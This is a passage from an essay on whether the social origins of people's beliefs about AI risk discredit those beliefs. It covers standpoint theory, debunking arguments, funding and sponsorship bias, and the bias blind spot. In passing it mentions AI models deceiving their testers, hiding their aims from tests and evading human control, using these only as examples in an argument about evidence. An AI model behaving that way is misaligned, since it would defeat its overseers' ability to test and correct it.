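3. If all knowledge is situated, nobody can know that some standpoints are less partial and less distorted than others.
4. Therefore, nobody can know that statement 2 is true.

Standpoint theorists assert the first two statements, so they seem to claim something that by their own account nobody can know. *The bias paradox* argues that everyone who rejects absolute objectivity faces this problem, not only feminists. Mannheim had already faced it when he trusted intellectuals to judge between ideologies.

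The third statement is the weak one, because people often compare partial views without having a complete one. Two street maps may both leave out most of a city, but a driver who reaches the river can see that one of them shows a bridge that isn't there. Antony herself thought that we need empirical research to tell whether a particular bias is good or bad. Some biases are plainly useful. For example, a child with no bias toward some grammars over others would probably never learn to speak.

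Engqvist gives the example of two scientists who want to know why rhesus monkeys mate more often when the females are ovulating. Karl assumes that the males initiate mating, and spends months trying to discover how they can tell when a female is ovulating. Josephine has seen her profession overlook women, so she wonders whether the females initiate it. Her social position helps her form this hypothesis, and she confirms it by watching the monkeys.

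Engqvist uses this to separate two senses of "justified". A belief is subjectively justified if it fits what a person already believes, and objectively justified if that kind of fit tends to lead to the truth. Social position affects subjective justification, while a better standpoint gives beliefs more objective justification, so the two claims of standpoint theory don't contradict each other. However, the distinction doesn't help an outsider tell whose beliefs lead to the truth. The monkeys' behaviour settles that in the example, but many disputes have no comparable evidence.

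Feminist philosophers have proposed several ways to tell good biases from bad ones. Rolin discusses three in the survey *Philosophy of Science*. One, Helen Longino's, relies on the scientific community, which needs public places for criticism, members who respond to it, shared standards, and equal authority for everyone except where expertise differs. People with different values will then notice assumptions that others miss. Some feminists object that racists could present themselves as a neglected minority and demand a hearing under the same rules.

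Elizabeth Anderson and Sharyn Clough propose testing values against experience. Anderson thinks values may guide research as long as they don't drive it to a predetermined conclusion. For instance, people who want to reduce sexual violence have good reason to find out how common it is and no interest in pretending that it has stopped. They might still be tempted to overstate it, so it matters whether their study could have produced a low figure. Miriam Solomon adds that values that lead to good research may still be morally bad. The Nazi research on smoking is a good example.

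Other philosophers keep the idea of a standpoint but limit it. They say that disadvantaged people may have an advantage in understanding some aspects of society, and that researchers have to find out which ones. They also say that nobody gets this advantage automatically. Gaining it usually takes a group of people who compare their experiences and gather evidence together.

Rolin thinks each of these approaches has something to offer. They also answer Antony's question in much the same way, by suggesting that partiality is a fault when it leads to error or prevents correction. Every observer sees AI from some social position, including a critic who complains that safety advocates see it from Silicon Valley. She still has to identify something that the advocates get wrong, or fail to see, because of their position.

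### What people harmed by AI can see

Many AI ethics scholars hold that people harmed by AI see its harms best. Gebru's institute, DAIR, has supported the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which people who label data and moderate content study their own workplaces. Joy Buolamwini's research is an excellent example of what Harding had in mind. It began when face-tracking software failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. The software worked for her lighter-skinned colleagues, so they had less reason to wonder about it. For *Gender Shades*, she and Gebru then tested facial analysis software on photographs of members of parliament from African and European countries. Her position led her to a question that she could answer with a test people in any position could check.

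The claim is most plausible when it concerns how a system treats the people subject to it. Suppose a program wrongly stops a woman's disability payments. She knows that nobody answered the helpline and that she sold her car to pay the rent. The agency's records may show only a closed case. She also has a stronger motive than the agency to find the mistake, because it harms her.

Even here, she doesn't know how often the program makes this mistake, or whether it makes it more often with people like her. To find out, someone has to compare many cases. Other people don't know that an algorithm has harmed them, for example by never showing them a job advertisement. Victims may also disagree about whether they want better software or a ban.

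The claim is weaker when it concerns what future systems will be able to do. A worker in Nairobi who has labelled descriptions of sexual abuse knows what the work does to people, but she learns very little from it about whether a model built five years from now could evade human control. Nobody has lived under such a system, so nobody has the daily experience on which a standpoint depends. If AI did threaten extinction, everyone would be in danger, and no group would have been through it before.

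People who have suffered from crude, unreliable software can't infer that later systems will be crude too. But their experience can help forecast how companies will behave when their products hurt people. A company that ignored complaints about a benefits program may ignore warnings about something more dangerous. People with this experience can also raise questions that forecasters neglect, such as who would suffer first if a powerful system failed without killing everyone.

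### What insiders can see

Engineers can likewise claim that the people who build a system understand it best. Engqvist thinks some positions outside marginalised groups may be privileged in certain domains, and defines epistemic privilege in a way that allows this. One person has epistemic privilege over another if social circumstances let the first know something the second can't. An employee who has seen the test results of an unreleased model has this privilege over the public.

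In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, made a similar point in an open letter. They wrote that the companies held a great deal of private information about what their systems could do and how dangerous they were, and that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account.

Harding would probably answer that good access doesn't guarantee a good standpoint. Engineers in the same few laboratories may share assumptions that none of them thinks to question, for example that past progress will continue or that a high test score means a useful product. They also rarely meet the people whose benefits a program stops. Their advantage is greatest when they describe how existing models behave in tests, and it shrinks as they look further ahead. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the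 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and both spent years at large technology companies. Hinton fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and LeCun thinks such fears are badly mistaken. If years of inside experience gave people a reliable view of the future, their predictions should be much closer.

Some people have both kinds of access. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins called them "outsiders within": people who work inside an institution but belong to a group it has marginalized. Gebru, a Black woman who co-led an ethics team at Google, fits the description. Her position gives considerable weight to her account of how Google treated criticism from its own staff, but adds hardly any to her view of what AI will be able to do in 2035.

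People with either kind of advantage can share what they know. Engqvist argues that social position affects what people are likely to notice and investigate, but that others can still learn from what they find. A woman who has lost her benefits can show a journalist the agency's letters. An engineer can publish test results only if her company lets her. The employees who signed the 2024 letter asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks.

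## If origins discredit one belief, do they discredit them all?

Suppose a man tells his neighbour that she fears AI only because she moved to Berkeley, where all her friends fear it. She could reply that he got most of his own beliefs from other people too, including the belief that the earth is round. If getting a belief from other people is enough to discredit it, most of what anyone believes is discredited. The man needs a principle that discredits her fear but not most of his own beliefs, and philosophers have found it hard to state one.

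### The general form of the argument

Debunking arguments usually run like this:

1. A person believes something because of a certain cause (the causal premise).
2. A belief with that kind of cause is unjustified (the epistemic principle).
3. Therefore, the person's belief is unjustified.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject a premise. Historians and sociologists can support the causal premise, as Gebru and Torres do when they trace people from the Extropians to LessWrong. Historical evidence can't establish the epistemic principle, which is a claim about what makes beliefs justified, and critics often leave it unstated. Egeland (2022), in *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation*, points out that an argument of this form explains little until someone says what is wrong with the cause. Guy Kahane answers that the cause is an off-track process,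 one that would produce the belief whether or not it was true.

Identifying what caused a belief doesn't always discredit it, since the cause may also be a good reason for the belief. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because you remember that his name is Owen. The memory both causes and supports the belief. A debunker has to find a cause that isn't a good reason. Someone who says "She fears AI because she read about models deceiving their testers" has explained her fear without debunking it.

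### What four versions of the principle take down

Richard Joyce, who wanted to debunk moral beliefs, thought that a belief must be less justified once we can explain it completely without assuming that it is true. We can call this principle "not caused by the truth". Egeland repeats two objections to it from the philosopher Shaun Nichols. A man who expects to go to work at eight tomorrow has good reason to expect it, but tomorrow's journey can't have caused his belief today. And the chemist Lavoisier had good evidence for his theory that heat is a substance called caloric. The theory is false, so its truth can't explain why he believed it, but he was still justified.

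This version would discredit most of the claims in the dispute about AI, because they are largely forecasts. Neither an extinction in 2040 nor its absence can cause what anyone believes today. The best repair is to also accept beliefs that share a cause with the event they predict. The orbits an astronomer measures, for example, lead to both an eclipse and her prediction of it. In the same way, a forecast about AI could be justified if it relies on features of present systems that will also shape later ones. People would then have to argue about those features rather than about who made the forecast.

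Kahane's version, "would have been held anyway", also discredits too many beliefs, though it sounds stricter about evidence. Egeland quotes White's example of jurors who have fingerprints, eyewitnesses and matching DNA. If conspirators had framed the defendant and planted all of it, the jurors would have seen the same evidence and still believed him guilty. By Kahane's standard, they therefore aren't justified in ruling out a conspiracy or in convicting him. An industry optimist who has tested a model thoroughly has a similar problem, because he would call it harmless even if it could hide its aims from every test. So does a safety advocate who relies on published experiments, because she would trust them even if researchers had forged them perfectly.

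A milder principle says that people aren't justified if they could easily have been wrong. This doesn't undermine the jurors' belief as long as such conspiracies are rare. Egeland objects even to this principle, using the example of a girl who asks her mother where babies come from. The mother had planned to say that storks bring them but, to her own surprise, tells the truth. The girl could easily have formed a false belief, yet Egeland thinks she now knows the facts. Not everyone will agree, because a mother who nearly lied isn't a very reliable source.

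Critics of AI safety most often argue that a belief is discredited if interest shaped it. That principle would also discredit a tenant's belief that her roof leaks, because she would like a lower rent, and a data worker's belief that he is underpaid. It would even discredit the belief that AI won't kill everyone, since we all have an interest in surviving. A more careful critic would say that an interest discredits a belief only when it has taken the place of evidence. Freud argued this way when he said that people believe in God because it would be very nice if there were one. If he was right about someone, that person's belief is unjustified, but a believer who relies on philosophical arguments can fairly ask Freud to answer them. Likewise, a critic of an AI investor has to show that the investor holds his belief because of his hopes and would not hold it on the evidence alone.

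The broadest version of the critique is that one would believe otherwise with a different history. People raised by flat-earthers would believe that the earth is flat, but this is no reason for the rest of us to doubt that it is round. Srinivasan (2015), in *The Archimedean Urge*, makes the same point about our knowledge that Paris is the capital of France, which depends on somebody having taught it to us. But sometimes a different history does seem to matter. Egeland describes a teenager in a devout Mormon community who realises that, elsewhere, they would have been just as sure of another religion. A good principle would explain why the teenager has more reason to doubt their belief than someone who was taught that Paris is the capital of France.

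Egeland concludes that no single principle makes debunking arguments work. A belief can be unjustified because the person's reason for it was never any good, because something else they know cancels that reason, or because the belief isn't properly based on the reason. A critic has to show which of these problems the belief has, and the answer depends on the details of the case.

### From one belief to all of them

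The complaint that debunking proves too much is itself a short argument:

1. The debunker's principle condemns every belief with a certain feature.
2. Some beliefs with that feature are plainly justified.
3. Therefore, the principle is false.

A debunker could deny the second statement and accept that hardly any beliefs are justified. But the argument would then count no more against AI safety than against geography, which would defeat the critic's purpose.

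Kahane showed in 2011 how easily an argument against a few beliefs can extend to others. Peter Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene had tried to debunk some common moral intuitions, such as the feeling that it is wrong to push one man to his death to save five. They traced these intuitions to emotional reactions that had helped our ancestors survive in small groups, and concluded that they don't count against utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most welfare. Kahane replied that evolution also helps explain why people think pain is bad. If an evolutionary origin discredits a moral belief, it discredits the belief that pain is bad, which utilitarians need.

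The best reply is to find a moral belief that evolution doesn't explain. Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek later argued that natural selection was unlikely to favour equal concern for strangers, so people must have reached it by reasoning. Their argument may protect impartiality from debunking, but natural selection seems to explain the dislike of pain very well. An AI ethics scholar who debunks longtermism by pointing to its psychological roots should check whether her own sense of fairness has similar roots.

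Critics who point to shameful origins have an even wider problem, which Queloz and Cueni (2019), in *Nietzsche as a Critic of Genealogical Debunking*, argue that Nietzsche saw clearly. He thought that anyone who looked far enough into the history of good things would find cruelty and blood. Slavery, for instance, helped give some ancient Greeks the leisure for philosophy. If shameful origins discredit values, they discredit all of them, including the ones that made those origins look shameful. On this reading, Nietzsche was attacking the assumption that a value needs a pure origin to be worth anything.

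Queloz and Cueni also describe a narrower argument, which works only against values whose claimed authority is incompatible with their real origins. A law said to come from God loses its divine authority if historians show that a king invented it. Similarly, effective altruists would have something to explain if they said impartial calculation led them to AI but their own records showed that they chose the cause first and did the calculations afterwards. The eugenic history of transhumanism doesn't undermine a person's views in this way if they give no weight to the movement's pedigree.

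### Bulver and the exempt theorist

In an essay of the 1940s, the novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis gave the name Bulverism to the habit of assuming that opponents are wrong and explaining how they came to be so silly, instead of refuting them. He named it after an invented character, Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five heard his father say that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answered, "Oh, you say that because you are a man," and Bulver realised that he would never have to refute anybody again. Lewis thought that Freudians and Marxists were especially prone to this habit.

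Lewis argued that explaining an error presupposes that there is one. Suppose someone claims to have plenty of money in the bank, and a friend suspects wishful thinking. The friend has to add up the figures to find out. The man's psychology becomes relevant only if the figures are wrong, when it may help explain his mistake. Lewis also put a dilemma to people who say that psychology or class taints our thoughts. If the taint discredits all thoughts, it discredits their theory too, which is roughly Mannheim's paradox. If it discredits only some, they need a way to tell which, and Lewis thought the only way was to examine the reasoning.

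Lewis is right about anyone who wants to show that a claim is false, but he is too strict about people who can't do the sums themselves. If the man's accountant was drunk when he added up the figures, the friend has good reason to distrust the total before anyone checks it. Most people are in the friend's position with AI, and their distrust of warnings about AI is reasonable as long as they don't go on to conclude that it is harmless.

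A critic can avoid Bulverism and still make a related mistake, which the American philosopher Maurice Mandelbaum named the self-excepting fallacy in 1962. It consists of making a general claim about everyone and failing to apply it to oneself. For example, a columnist might write that everybody's opinions about AI simply repeat those of their social circle, and present this as his own observation. His argument needs the claim to cover everyone, since otherwise his opponents might be exceptions. But if it does, readers have no reason to treat his observation as anything more than his circle's opinion.

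It is sometimes reasonable to exempt yourself from a general claim. A guest who says that everyone at a party is drunk can leave herself out if she has had only water. So the columnist's best reply is to change "everybody" to "most people" and explain why he is different, for example by showing that he changed his mind against his friends' wishes. His opponents may then have evidence of the same kind. David Bloor instead accepts that the theory covers the theorist and denies that this discredits anybody.

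### What should people do when they learn why they believe something?

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between truths of meaning, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and truths about the world. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, and it disturbed him that this was probably because he had gone to Oxford.

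White thinks the worry is really about disagreement. On this view, Cohen should be troubled that equally clever people reached the opposite view, but his own history gives him no additional reason for doubt. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, replies that history can matter even when nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed a whole country into the same belief, everyone there would agree, but a citizen who found out would have good reason to doubt it. Vavova thinks learning about an irrelevant influence matters when it is evidence of error, and that disagreement is another kind of such evidence.

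In her main example, you take part in an experiment in which you watch a short video and then read data on whether pets relieve the suffering of elderly patients. You find the data convincing and buy your grandmother a puppy. Then the experimenters write to say that half of the videos contained hidden cues that made viewers misread the data as strong support, and they won't tell you which video you saw. You can't reassure yourself by saying, "Pets do help, and I believe that they do, so luckily I must have seen the ordinary video." You have about a 50 per cent chance of having been misled, whereas an experimenter who saw no video knows that someone might conceivably have primed her too, but has no particular reason to think so.

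Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it still holds when they set aside the belief and the arguments for it. This principle doesn't require the geography pupil to revise anything, because the pupil has no reason to think that French teachers lie about Paris. It does apply to Cohen, because he considered Oxford and Harvard equally good at training philosophers. If two equally good schools regularly produce opposite opinions, something other than the truth is affecting opinions in at least one of them.

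Some philosophers think the same evidence can reasonably support more than one conclusion, so two people can disagree about AI without either being irrational. Vavova replies that this removes only part of the worry. Even if several standards of reasoning are acceptable, people can fail to meet their own, and an irrelevant influence may be a sign that they have failed.

To apply the principle to herself, the neighbour in Berkeley can set aside her opinion of AI and ask whether her friends are better placed to judge it than the people she would have met elsewhere, such as in a sceptical university department. If she thinks the two groups are equally careful and well informed, she should become less confident. If her friends have made better short-term predictions about AI, she can stay closer to her present view. A sceptic in that department should ask the same question about his colleagues.

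Srinivasan's best objection concerns the demand for independence. In her example, an old friend, Robert, whose judgement you have always trusted, turns out to think homosexuality is immoral. Neither of you can persuade the other. Srinivasan thinks you should probably conclude that Robert's judgement is impaired on this subject, and your only ground for saying so is that homosexuality isn't immoral. If that is acceptable, people can sometimes use a disputed belief to dismiss evidence against it.

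The example is persuasive because many people are more certain of that moral belief than of anything they know about Robert's reliability. Nobody has good grounds for such certainty about what AI will do in twenty years. A safety advocate who calls every sceptic's judgement impaired because extinction is likely, or a sceptic who calls every advocate's judgement impaired because it is unlikely, is much closer to the person reassuring herself about the puppy.

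People sometimes can't tell how much an influence has affected them. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, discusses "gray cases", in which learning about an influence is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief. The neighbour may be in such a case. If so, she would be sensible to seek out good critics of her view, even if she goes on holding it.

### Does scepticism about origins defeat itself?

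Srinivasan examines five arguments that philosophers have used, or could use, to discredit their own discipline by its origins. She finds the same weakness in all of them. The one she considers most promising is about unreliability:

1. The origins of our philosophical judgments are strong evidence that our method could easily have led us to the opposite judgments, and nothing defeats this evidence.
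2. Whenever we have such evidence about a judgment, we ought to abandon it.
3. Therefore, we ought to abandon our philosophical judgments.

But the second statement is itself a philosophical judgment. Srinivasan suspects that people's opinion of it depends heavily on whether they studied philosophy at Oxford early in this century. If so, the argument implies that its readers should abandon one of its own premises. *Self-Undermining Skepticisms* (2015), a blog post about Sharon Street's attack on moral realism, makes the same objection to a principle it calls genetic debunking. An abstract principle about belief has no effects in the world, so its truth can't have caused anyone to accept it, and by the principle's own standard nobody should accept it.

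The usual reply is that the principle comes from a better source than the judgments it attacks. Robert Cummins, who distrusts philosophers' intuitions, says his arguments are grounded in psychology and successful scientific practice. Srinivasan finds this optimistic. Science supports the general idea that reliability matters, but no experiment has tested anything as specific as the second statement. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to discredit a whole branch of philosophy, but less serious for a critic who argues that one funder distorted one set of forecasts, because that critic can rely on the general idea.

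Readers of the blog post raised other doubts about using self-defeat as a defence. One suggested that if a principle undermines itself, we may be unjustified in believing it but still not justified in rejecting it. Another had once met a drunk man who was sure the world was about to end because he had seen it in a vision. If origins never matter, it is hard to explain why drugs would make the vision less credible. The blogger replied that the man had no good evidence, whatever he had taken. That is reasonable, but a vision is surely poor evidence because drink and drugs can produce one whether or not the world is ending.

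A self-defeating argument can also count against opponents who accept its premises. Srinivasan gives the example of the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who argued from his opponents' assumptions and claimed to hold none himself. This is "ad hominem" in Locke's old sense. If a safety advocate dismisses sceptics on the ground that they would doubt the danger whatever the evidence, a critic can apply the same test to the advocate without accepting it. An advocate who would believe in the danger whatever the evidence then has to give up either the test or the belief.

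Srinivasan explores three ways for philosophers to resist such an attack, without endorsing any of them. One is to accept that knowledge can depend on a good deal of luck. *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* gives the example of William Paley, who thought living things showed the work of a designer and died four years before Darwin was born. People today know better partly because they were born later, and few find that troubling. One likely reason is that Paley would probably have changed his mind if he had seen Darwin's evidence. Neither side in the AI dispute can yet produce evidence that would so plainly have changed the other's mind, so neither can comfortably say it was simply lucky to be right.

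Regina Rini raised a different problem in 2016 for arguments that use psychology to debunk moral judgments. Debunkers claim that a judgment came from a mental process that doesn't respond to anything morally important. But deciding what is morally important takes another moral judgment. Rini argued that we then have to ask which process produced that judgment and whether that process responds to anything morally important, and so on without end. Debunkers can't simply refuse to explain their own judgments, because they began by demanding a psychological explanation of other people's.

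For instance, a critic might say that longtermists care about digital people in the far future only because they enjoy large calculations, and that this enjoyment is morally irrelevant. A longtermist can reply that the critic believes this only because she dislikes arithmetic. The longtermist must then claim that this dislike is morally irrelevant too, and the critic can ask what led the longtermist to believe that.

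The best way out is to look for failures that anyone can recognise without first settling what is right. If a person judges the same dilemma differently depending on which of two questions comes first, at least one of the answers is wrong, whatever morality requires. Rini's regress also does little to weaken arguments about factual beliefs. Psychologists don't need to make any moral judgment to show that sitters at a séance push the glass.

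### How feedback can stop the spread

A debunker doesn't have to condemn every belief that has a cause, because only some ways of forming beliefs are corrected by the facts. McBrayer (2018), in *The Epistemology of Genealogies*, uses the example of a car's fuel gauge. Suppose you believe the tank is full because the gauge reads "full". If a friend tests the gauge and finds it accurate, you have more reason to believe the tank is full than before. If the friend finds that the wire to the tank is cut, you should stop believing that the tank is full, but you have no reason to think it is empty. If the friend finds that the float is fitted backwards, so that an empty tank reads "full", you should conclude that the tank is empty.

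The friend who discovers the cut wire has found a fault in this gauge without casting doubt on all gauges, and he can check his method, for instance by draining the tank. Jonathan Weinberg, whom Srinivasan quotes, uses this kind of distinction to limit his attack on philosophers' intuitions, sparing the judgments of chess masters and doctors because they have plenty of outside support. Chess players tend to lose when they misjudge a position, but philosophers may never get such feedback on their judgments about thought experiments.

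Srinivasan asks what counts as an outside check, since scientists who test human eyesight still have to use their eyes to read the results. At some point everyone relies on methods they can't check from outside. But people on all sides of the AI dispute rely on their eyes and on ordinary arithmetic, so this general doubt gives no reason to trust one camp less than another, unlike the cut wire, which is a reason to trust one particular gauge less.

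McBrayer argues that a belief's embarrassing origin can't take away reasons that were never part of that origin. Suppose a researcher first worried about AI because of a transhumanist mailing list, but now relies on experiments she has run herself. Discrediting the mailing list would not weaken the evidence from her experiments. If the mailing list had been wrong nearly every time, that would be some evidence against the belief, as with the fuel gauge's reversed float, but a critic would have to produce that record.

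Philosophers have not yet turned this into a principle that works for every subject. Bakka (2023), in *Debunking Debunked?*, finds that most current debunking arguments about morality rely on implausible principles, prove too much, defeat themselves or need hard-to-accept assumptions about knowledge. Bakka thinks future debunkers may be able to avoid these problems. Moral beliefs are an especially hard case because nobody can independently check which ones are right.

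### Four people paid to believe something

"They are paid to believe it" is a popular argument, so it makes a good test. Imagine four people:

- A safety researcher at a nonprofit believes that advanced AI could kill everyone.
- An ethicist with a foundation grant believes that a program for screening job applicants rejects disabled people unfairly.
- An investor with shares in AI companies believes that the risk of catastrophe is negligible.
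- A climate scientist at a public university believes that burning fossil fuels has warmed the planet.

Under the crudest principle, a belief is unjustified if someone gets paid while holding it. This would discredit all four, along with every paid doctor's belief in vaccines. It also equates payment for work with payment for a conclusion.

A better principle would discredit a belief when the person would lose money by giving it up. The climate scientist would keep her salary if she changed her mind, and she might become famous if she proved her colleagues wrong. The investor would have to sell his shares, probably at a lower price if other people came to agree with him. The safety researcher might have to find another job, and the ethicist might not get her grant renewed. This separates the climate scientist from the others, but for a poor reason. If she moved to an environmental campaign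 group that would dismiss her for changing her mind, the principle would discredit her belief, although her evidence would be the same.

Her evidence survives the move because many people can check it. Thermometers and satellites measure the warming, rival teams in many countries analyse the data, and oil companies have long had the money and the motive to find a serious mistake. So the principle should discredit a belief only when the person would lose money by changing their mind and no outside check would be likely to expose an error. That version doesn't discredit the climate scientist's belief, wherever she works. It also doesn't discredit the ethicist's claim if other people can send the program matched applications that differ only in whether the applicant is disabled, and count how many of each it rejects. If the company refuses access, her claim becomes harder to check, but the refusal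 isn't evidence that she is biased.

This version still goes too far, because it would make a belief unjustified even if the person has excellent arguments for it. The safety researcher may have thought about the subject for years, and her salary doesn't make her reasoning worse. A narrower principle covers only how much other people should rely on her testimony. If someone would lose money by giving up a claim, and outside checks would be unlikely to expose an error in it, their assertion is weak evidence that the claim is true.

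Under this principle, the word of the safety researcher or the investor deserves little weight, and that of the ethicist and the climate scientist deserves more. The stated reason is that other people can catch the ethicist's and the climate scientist's mistakes, but nobody can yet check a forecast that extinction will or won't happen. The principle does not discredit anyone's arguments. It also treats the researcher and the investor alike, so it doesn't support using money as a reason to dismiss only one of them.

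The principle applies to individual claims, so one of a person's claims can pass and another can fail. The safety researcher's report that a model deceived its testers deserves more trust if another laboratory can repeat the experiment. An investor's statement about a company's sales can eventually be checked against the company's audited accounts. If the ethicist says that the program's designers secretly despise disabled people, counting rejected applications won't confirm it. The climate scientist's estimate of economic damage in 2150 is also much harder to check than her measurements of past warming.

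The principle doesn't discredit itself, either. Hardly anyone would lose money by giving it up, and people can test it against past cases, such as the cigarette makers' research council, whose paid conclusions outsiders eventually checked against the evidence on smoking. It may need changes, because it doesn't cover people who would lose friends or a reputation by changing their minds, and those may matter more than money to many people in all four camps.

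## Are all the camps biased to the same degree?

People who answer an accusation of bias with "everyone is biased" usually mean that the biases cancel out, which follows only if they are about equally strong. If one bathroom scale is off by 100 grams and another by 10 kilograms, people should still use the first. In other fields, researchers have measured how much politics and money affect judgements and published results. The studies of AI are smaller, and most can't establish whether someone's job or friends caused their opinion.

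### Three explanations for the same pattern

Suppose a survey finds that nearly everyone who works for an AI safety organisation fears AI, while hardly anyone at a chip company does. This pattern could have at least three explanations, and only one of them supports the conclusion a genealogical critic might draw, that people believe what they are paid to believe.

Self-interest can change what people believe. An engineer might join the chip company with no opinion about AI risk, receive shares, and gradually come to find the danger implausible.

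People can also join the camp they already agree with. Suppose 100 of 1,000 graduates fear AI. If 50 of those 100 join safety organisations and no one else does, everyone there will fear AI, even though no one has changed their mind.

Or funders can choose people whose views they like. Imagine that 20 researchers, half of them worried about AI, apply to a donor who shares the worry and has ten grants to give. If the donor picks the ten worried applicants and the rest find other work, the field will look unanimous even though, again, no one has changed their mind.

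If the shares changed the engineer's opinion, other people have good reason to discount it. The graduates feared AI before anyone paid them to work on it, so their salaries can't have caused the fear, though it may still be mistaken. But their agreement with each other gives outsiders little reason to believe them, because those who disagreed never joined. The donor's choices don't change the quality of any researcher's work, but they do narrow what the field studies.

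Friendship can work in the same three ways. Friends persuade each other, people look for friends who think as they do, and groups decide whom to invite.

### Seeing bias in other people

One reason each camp finds the others more biased is the "bias blind spot", which the Stanford psychologists Pronin, Lin and Ross named in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002). In three surveys, people rated themselves as less subject to various biases than the average American, their classmates in a seminar, or fellow travellers at an airport. In the paper's final study, participants explained how they had done on a test. People tend to do this in a self-serving way, for example by calling a test unfair after a bad result. The participants noticed this bias in another person's explanation but not in their own, which was just as self-serving. Other psychologists have since found the blind spot many times, even in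 children.

Pronin (2007), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, identified two main sources of the blind spot besides the wish to think well of oneself. People look inward for signs of bias and find none, because bias usually works without their noticing. They are also convinced they see things as they are, so they assume anyone who disagrees must be biased.

So it means little when a safety researcher or an investor sincerely says that they have examined their conscience and money doesn't affect their views. Each camp's impression that the others are more biased is also poor evidence. It is "off-track", in Kahane's terms, because people would probably have it whether or not it was true.

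But these studies compare what people say about themselves with what they say about others. They don't measure how biased anyone is, and some people who think they are less biased than average are right. So the blind spot is a reason to distrust one's own ranking of the camps, but not a reason to think the camps are equally biased.

### Partisan bias in American politics

Psychologists have compared the biases of two opposing sides most thoroughly in American politics. In *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2019) combined the results of 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants. The experiments tested whether people judge the same information more favourably when it suits their politics. For example, an experimenter might describe a gun control study to two groups, changing only whether it found that gun control works, and ask both groups to rate its methods.

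The average effect was a correlation of 0.245, on a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means that politics completely determines the judgement. That is roughly equivalent to 62 per cent of people approving of a study when it suited their side, but only 38 per cent approving of the same study when it didn't. The figure was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, and Ditto and colleagues concluded that the two sides were about equally biased.

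Baron and Jost rejected this conclusion in *False Equivalence* (2019). According to the reply from Ditto's team, *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019), Baron and Jost argued that the choice of experiments favoured a finding of equal bias, and that social psychologists are too inclined to treat the two sides as equivalent. Ditto's team defended the experiments as a fair comparison covering a wide variety of central political issues.

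Baron and Jost also objected that the experiments may not measure bias at all. People with good reasons for a belief should be suspicious of a study that contradicts it. A physicist who reads that someone has built a perpetual-motion machine is right to look for a mistake in the experiment. Two sides could therefore get the same score even if only one of them is being sensible.

This objection would be hard to avoid in a similar experiment about AI. Suppose safety advocates trust a test more when it finds that a model deceives its users than when the result is reassuring. They may be biased, or they may have read a dozen sound papers that gave them reason to expect deception. To tell which, the experimenter would need to know how good their earlier evidence was, and that is what the camps disagree about.

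The political result doesn't transfer easily to AI. Liberals and conservatives are two enormous groups, most of whose members have no professional stake in the questions, while the four AI camps are small and many of their members earn a living from the subject. Equal partisan bias in America is a reason to be wary of anyone who assumes that only the other camp is biased, but it is weak evidence about how an investor's bias compares with a grant-funded researcher's.

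### What sponsors do to drug trials

The effect of money is easier to measure in medicine, where companies and independent researchers often test the same kinds of product. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Lundh and colleagues, reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the sponsor's product worked, with a margin of error from 1.17 to 1.37. So if 100 out of 200 independent studies favoured a product, about 127 out of 200 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, and their conclusions matched their results less often. Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate-quality and the evidence on conclusions as low-quality.

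A reader who checked only the methods of the sponsored studies would have missed the problem. On most standard checks these studies were as good as the others, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment.

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, looked for the source of the difference by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs. For example, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, paid for 14 trials of it against Prozac, a rival company's drug. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of the three that others funded.

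Across all the drugs in Oostrom's data, a drug's advantage over the alternatives looked 49 per cent larger when its maker sponsored the trial. Most of this difference arose because trials in which the maker's drug did well were more likely to be published. The difference shrank when she added unpublished trials. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance, which makes a missing result easier to notice.

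She also found that companies choose more effective drugs to test and weaker drugs to compare them with. Simple comparisons of sponsored and independent studies, like those in the Cochrane review, therefore partly reflect what the companies decided to test. All of this can happen without any scientist changing their mind. A company that publishes 12 good results and withholds the bad ones is more like the donor who picks the worried applicants than like the engineer whose shares changed his opinion.

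*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) uses medical evidence to argue that company ties also deserve attention in research on language software. It adds a much larger figure from nutrition, where the odds of a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion were seven times as high in studies fully funded by industry as in studies with no industry money. The effect of sponsorship evidently varies widely between subjects, so we can't assume that 1.27 applies to AI.

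Drug trials are an imperfect guide to AI forecasts for other reasons. A trial measures whether patients got better, and an independent team can repeat it. A forecast about the next thirty years can't yet be checked against outcomes, and nobody can repeat those years. Forecasts may therefore be easier to distort, since a forecaster can adjust many assumptions without contradicting any measurement. A drug company also earns money directly from a good result. An AI company has a similar interest in a reassuring safety test, but a donor who pays for research on extinction doesn't obviously get richer if the researchers find that extinction is likely. The donor may still want to hear that he was right to worry, but drug trials don't measure how strong that wish is.

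### A survey of AI experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, compared opinions about AI by type of job. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at a large machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with the following averages:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
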